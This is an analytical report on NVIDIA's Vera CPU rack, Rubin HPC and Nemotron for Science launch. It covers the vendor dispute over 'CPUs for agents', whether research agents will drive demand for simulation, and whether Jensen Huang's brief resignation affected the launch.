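- Cadence Jasper does formal verification. It tries to prove that no possible input can make the design break a given rule.

Both kinds of work have depended heavily on CPUs because they need fast individual cores and efficient memory. They resemble the "unaccelerated" scientific programs NVIDIA built the rack for, but do much less floating-point arithmetic.

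At the same time, NVIDIA added physics and mathematics libraries to its Agent Toolkit so that agents could call simulation software as they would any other tool. NVIDIA also describes a Synopsys agent that helps design cooling for GPUs. It sets up and runs simulations in Ansys Icepak and processes the results without an engineer's help. The agent therefore carries out most of the research cycle, but to find a better cooling design rather than a molecule.

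The 1.5-times speedup applies to the two verification programs, not to a complete cycle with an agent. If verification took nine hours of a ten-hour cycle, it would drop to six hours and the cycle to seven, making the cycle about 1.4 times faster. NVIDIA could publish a much stronger result by giving the same agent the same design task on Vera and on an x86 server, then comparing the time and energy each needed to produce a working design.

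### The dispute over CPUs for agents

NVIDIA markets Vera as "the CPU for Agents", according to AI Catalog. When NVIDIA launched the chip in March, it also called Vera the first processor built specifically for AI agents and reinforcement learning. Two AMD executives objected to this kind of claim in November, a few days before SC26.

The AMD executives' argument is mainly that processors take years to design. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims* quotes AMD as saying it "didn't magically know four years ago" that agents would become important. ChatGPT did not exist four years before Vera's launch. 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of the interview, *AMD高管质疑英伟达、Arm“智能体CPU* (2026), attributes the point to Madhu Rangarajan, a vice-president at AMD. Mike Clark, the chief architect of AMD's Zen cores, added that AMD wouldn't claim to have foreseen agents when it began work on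 Zen 6, the core in its new Venice processors.

Rangarajan also argued that customers need a range of CPUs because an agent's work is too varied for one specialised chip. Agents call models, run tools and code, search data and coordinate all of these. The argument suits AMD, which sells a wide range of CPUs while NVIDIA sells one current server CPU, but it is still reasonable. In the research cycle, a script that checks a file needs one fast core for a second, while a simulation may need thousands of cores and high memory bandwidth for hours.

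NVIDIA largely conceded the point about time. Roach (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*, that the company replied it had relied on basic principles and "product intuition". The head of its CPU business also argued that memory bandwidth will be critical for future agents.

This reply seems inconsistent with NVIDIA's slogan from March, at least for the design of the chip. The slogan fits NVIDIA's later decisions better, such as the 256-processor rack for agent sandboxes. AMD's brochure *5 Ways CPUs Are Driving Fast, Efficient Agentic AI* also uses similar wording, describing EPYC processors from the generation before Venice as "purpose-built to run efficient agentic AI".

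The companies agree that agents will increase demand for CPUs. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, argued this at a conference in July, according to *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs* (Constantin, 2026). Each company has published figures that favour its own CPU. AMD's figures are in its *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) covers the figures for Arm, which now sells a server processor called the AGI CPU.

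| Company | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | A rack of Venice chips does 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Veras, and a rack of EPYC 9965s does 2.37 times as much | Model of racks limited to 100 kilowatts |
| Arm | The AGI CPU is 20% faster than an EPYC 9755, and nearly twice as fast per rack | Seven tests in a method Arm developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, with rack results from a model |
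| NVIDIA | Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip | NVIDIA's own tests |

If both companies had used the EPYC 9965 as the x86 chip, AMD's and NVIDIA's results for a fixed amount of power would differ by a factor of 3.8. Some of the gap comes from AMD's decision to include web servers, databases and similar software around the agents, which benefit from a large number of cores. AMD also had no measurements of Vera and instead scaled up results for Grace, as Overclock3D's *AMD claims huge CPU advantage over Nvidia’s “Vera” chips* notes.

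A laboratory can mostly ignore these comparisons. In the ten-hour cycle, ordinary CPU work outside the simulation takes about 45 minutes. Doubling the speed of that work would shorten the cycle by about 4%, while doubling the speed of the simulation would shorten it by 45%. NVIDIA's point about memory bandwidth is sound for memory-bound simulations, whether an agent or a person starts them. The best guide to a CPU for research agents is therefore its speed on the laboratory's own simulation programs.

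### Whether more agents will mean more simulations

NVIDIA argues more broadly that agents will create demand for simulation hardware because they can propose candidates and start jobs around the clock. A desktop computer running the model can keep one and a half racks busy with simulations. This supports NVIDIA's argument because it removes one traditional limit on simulation, the time researchers spend preparing inputs and reading results.

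The shortage of scientific data is another reason to expect more demand. When experiments are slow or expensive, laboratories can train a model on simulated results instead. Satheesh and colleagues note that only about two million crystal structures are publicly available and that simulating one can take hours on a supercomputer. Simulating a million more at two hours each would take 1,000 servers about 83 days if each handled one crystal at a time.

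But a trained model can also replace simulations. A model trained on the LitmusBench questions can predict solubility directly, in seconds. If such a model correctly rejects nine out of ten poor candidates in step 2, an agent can consider ten times as many molecules with the same number of simulations. The total number of simulations could then rise or fall, depending on how many more candidates researchers want to examine and how far they trust the predictions.

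In some fields the hard part comes after the simulation. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether models can find new materials that insulate electrically but conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. It checks the candidates with density functional theory, which calculates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. All seven models found materials that passed. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run, but only one of its materials had a plausible method of manufacture, and none of the other six models' materials did. These models are some months old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a laboratory with candidates it doesn't know how to make would gain more from advice on making them than from a longer list.

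A computing centre's fixed budget also limits how many simulations agents can run. Excess requests would join a queue, and the centre would have to decide which agents should get time. An agent that submits a hundred jobs at once also learns less from each job than one that submits ten, studies the results and then chooses the next ten. Agents could therefore fill a supercomputer without producing much more science, unless the centre judges them by useful results.

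Even if the number of simulations rises sharply, many of the new ones may run on GPUs. NVIDIA emphasises GPU-accelerated software in its agent tools, and a laboratory that designs a new workflow for agents will usually prefer a program with a GPU version. Agents may also reduce the number of CPU-only programs. NVIDIA lists testing code, analysing errors and recommending fixes among the uses of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and moving an old Fortran model to GPUs consists largely of such work, although researchers would still have to validate the new version. As more programs move to GPUs, laboratories would have less reason to buy a rack of 192 CPUs and might buy Rubin HPC instead.

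## The launch and NVIDIA's change of chief executive

Jensen Huang ran NVIDIA while it developed the products it announced on 16 November, but finance chief Colette Kress was in charge on the day of the launch. Huang had resigned four days earlier and returned a week later. The known dates suggest that the launch would have had the same date and much the same content if Huang had stayed. The effect of his departure on product schedules is harder to judge, because NVIDIA first gave dates for the rack and Rubin HPC after he had left.

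### From the resignation to the Senate hearing

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November | Huang resigns as president, chief executive and director. Kress becomes interim chief executive and Harvey Jones becomes chair |
| Monday 16 November | NVIDIA announces the Vera CPU rack, Rubin HPC and Nemotron for Science |
| Tuesday 17 November | NVIDIA reports its quarterly results and holds its first earnings call without Huang |
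| Monday 23 November | NVIDIA announces Huang's reinstatement |
| Thursday 3 December | Huang testifies at a Senate hearing |

Kress had been finance chief since 2013 and kept that job while she led the company. Jones was the first person to chair NVIDIA's board. He once ran Synopsys, whose chip-design software NVIDIA now runs on Vera. NVIDIA said in its 12 November statement that the board would consider internal and external candidates for permanent chief executive.

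Huang left after two weeks of reports about his personal conduct. The New York Times reported that US intelligence believed someone with whom he had a relationship had been recruited by China to spy on him, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026). Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

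On the earnings call, the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Within a week, it voted unanimously to reinstate him. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) dates the vote to 22 November, the day before the announcement. NVIDIA said the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Kress returned to serving only as finance chief, and Jones stayed on as chair. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that President Trump called the reinstatement "the correct and proper decision".

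The inquiries continued after Huang's return. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort, and a second committee now oversees export controls and national security. NVIDIA is also looking for its first chief compliance officer.

At the Senate hearing, Huang apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips, according to PBS News. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said NVIDIA had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA, but lawmakers indicated that they would continue their own investigation.

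### Coverage in the Hindustan Times

On 12 November the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, covered Kress's appointment in *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* (2026) and the company's statement in *Nvidia lauds Jensen Huang’s ‘profound’ contributions; says search for permanent CEO underway* (2026). The next day it published *Jensen Huang is out. His successor has the toughest job in tech* (2026), an analysis of a company "built around one man".

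Two more articles followed the launch. *Nvidia's Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* (18 November 2026) covers demand, past deals and the succession. *'We've got this': Nvidia interim CEO reassures staff after Jensen Huang's exit* (19 November 2026) covers Kress's message to employees after the results.

None of the five headlines or summaries mentions Nemotron for Science, the Vera rack or Rubin HPC, so they provide no evidence that the newspaper linked the launch to the resignation.

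The resignation was the biggest news about NVIDIA that week, so an article about the launch could easily have mentioned it as background. The claim that NVIDIA timed the launch to look stable is much stronger, and the claim that the resignation caused the launch is stronger still. Both can be checked against what NVIDIA and its customers had already done.

### Whether the resignation changed the launch

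NVIDIA had one full working day, a Friday, between the resignation and the launch. Even if its managers had started planning for Huang's departure when the first reports appeared, they would have had little more than two weeks. They could have rewritten a press release in that time, but could not have developed a rack and lined up four manufacturers to sell it.

The launch fell between Huang's resignation and NVIDIA's results because the conference and the results were both already scheduled. The SC conference takes place every November, and its organisers choose the dates years ahead. Supercomputer companies save announcements for it, and AMD used the same conference to promote its own scientific GPU. The statement of 12 November described the date of NVIDIA's results as "previously scheduled".

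Work on the hardware began much earlier. AMD's remark that it couldn't have foreseen AI agents "four years ago" suggests that a server processor takes about that long to develop, and NVIDIA didn't dispute this when it spoke to Roach. If Vera took about as long, NVIDIA began work on it around 2022.

NVIDIA's plan to sell Vera without GPUs was also public well before November. Finder reported in *Delivering Vera* that Ian Buck, who spoke for the company at the launch, had personally delivered Vera systems to customers when the chip began shipping at scale. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Hot Chips 2026* that NVIDIA was pushing deeper into standalone server processors, a market that Intel and AMD have long dominated.

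Scientific customers had also made their choices before the launch. NVIDIA (2026) announced Vera Rubin systems for three computing centres in June, and Bull announced the German climate centre's order about three weeks before the launch. According to an undated NVIDIA post, Los Alamos plans to put 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs in its Mission supercomputer, alongside the nodes with GPUs. Twelve of the new racks would hold 2,304, although HPE is building Mission with its own hardware. The Los Alamos plan is the clearest sign so far that a large laboratory wants many Vera CPUs without GPUs, and a purchase of that size takes months to plan.

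Nemotron for Science also needed preparation. Lila Sciences had already trained and tested its own version of the model by the launch, and very likely started that work before Huang resigned.

Rubin HPC is the only announcement that NVIDIA could plausibly have added late. NVIDIA disclosed so little about the chip that it needed no finished product or customer for the preview. The preview would also have been a convenient way to show that NVIDIA's long-term plans were intact.

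Competition from AMD is a more ordinary explanation for the preview. Supercomputing centres choose machines years ahead, and AMD's MI430X is due before Rubin HPC. Whoever was running the company, NVIDIA had a good reason to tell those centres about its competing chip before they signed contracts. NVIDIA's internal planning documents could show whether the resignation prompted the preview, but without them there is no specific evidence that it did.

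Buck's job would make him an obvious spokesman at a supercomputing conference even with Huang in office, so his role isn't evidence of a change of plan either. His statement in NVIDIA's release is about processors, memory, networking and software, and doesn't mention the leadership.

NVIDIA had a strong incentive to appear stable. Stanciuc reports that the company had lost about $600 billion in market value since the board announced its investigation, and that the shares fell as much as another 10% on news of the resignation. By 17 November, the shares were at their cheapest valuation in 13 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's First Earnings Call Without Jensen Huang* (2026).

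A product launch for supercomputing centres would have been a weak way to reassure investors, though, because they were waiting for the next day's revenue forecast, particularly for news about sales in China. NVIDIA's shares fell 4.1% on the day of the launch, but Google's fell by the same percentage, so the drop probably had little to do with the new products.

### What NVIDIA's leaders said about the schedule

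The most direct statement came from Jones, who said on the day Huang resigned that he expected NVIDIA's "product roadmap to continue without interruption". He was referring to the whole company and named no product or date.

Other assurances from the board that month did not last. It expressed confidence in Huang on 8 November and accepted his resignation four days later. It then ruled out his return on 17 November and reinstated him within a week. A chip's schedule depends far more on engineering and manufacturing than on personnel decisions, but a laboratory should still put more weight on a delivery date in a contract than on a general promise.

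Accounts of the earnings call focus on money and the succession. The Hindustan Times reported on 18 November that Kress signalled accelerating demand and caution about "backstopping", or guaranteeing other companies' obligations. NVIDIA had also begun its search for a permanent chief executive. The accounts do not include a date for the Vera rack or Rubin HPC among their main points.

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Huang resigned more than two weeks later, so the results are little help in judging how the company performed without him. The Vera Rubin platform brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is about 17% of the total, so the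 platform that Rubin HPC will join was already selling well while Huang was in charge.

NVIDIA's forecast is more relevant because the company made it under Kress. It raised its revenue outlook for fiscal 2028 (about February 2027 to January 2028). Customers could first receive the Vera rack during that period, but it ends around the start of the year Rubin HPC is expected, so the higher forecast doesn't indicate whether the GPU is on time.

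NVIDIA's forecast is weak evidence even for the rack, because the company could deliver its scientific racks months late without any visible effect on the forecast. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter, or nearly $50 million an hour. The entire €40 million contract for the German climate centre's HLRE-5 is worth roughly one hour of that revenue.

Price may be a more immediate concern for buyers. Shilov reports that rising costs led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, when most of the first racks would ship. A laboratory with a fixed budget should ask its supplier how long a quoted price will hold.

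NVIDIA's announcement of Huang's return covers the board's decision, the investigation and the new compliance arrangements, but gives no product dates, so the best available dates are still those from the launch. Because NVIDIA hadn't published earlier dates for either product, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change of leadership caused a delay before the launch.

A long absence might have mattered more, because about 60 department heads reported directly to Huang, according to IANS's *Nvidia interim CEO Kress vows to continue role in 'powering AI revolution'* (2026). Disagreements between departments could therefore easily reach the chief executive, perhaps including one over how to divide Rubin HPC's area between double-precision circuits and AI.

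But Huang was away for only 11 days, and at the launch even the start of 2028 was more than 13 months off. If every decision about Rubin HPC had waited for his return, the pause would have taken less than 3% of that time. Hardware projects often absorb delays of that size.

The investigations could last much longer and take up more of senior managers' time. They could also lead to tighter export controls, but the best-known buyers of Vera systems for science are in Germany and the United States, so those buyers are less exposed to such rules than AI companies in Asia.

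A laboratory counting on Rubin HPC faces a bigger risk from ordinary changes of plan, such as the apparent shelving of Rubin CPX, than from the change of chief executive. NVIDIA had already left CPX out of its rack lineup by March 2026, when Huang's position was secure.
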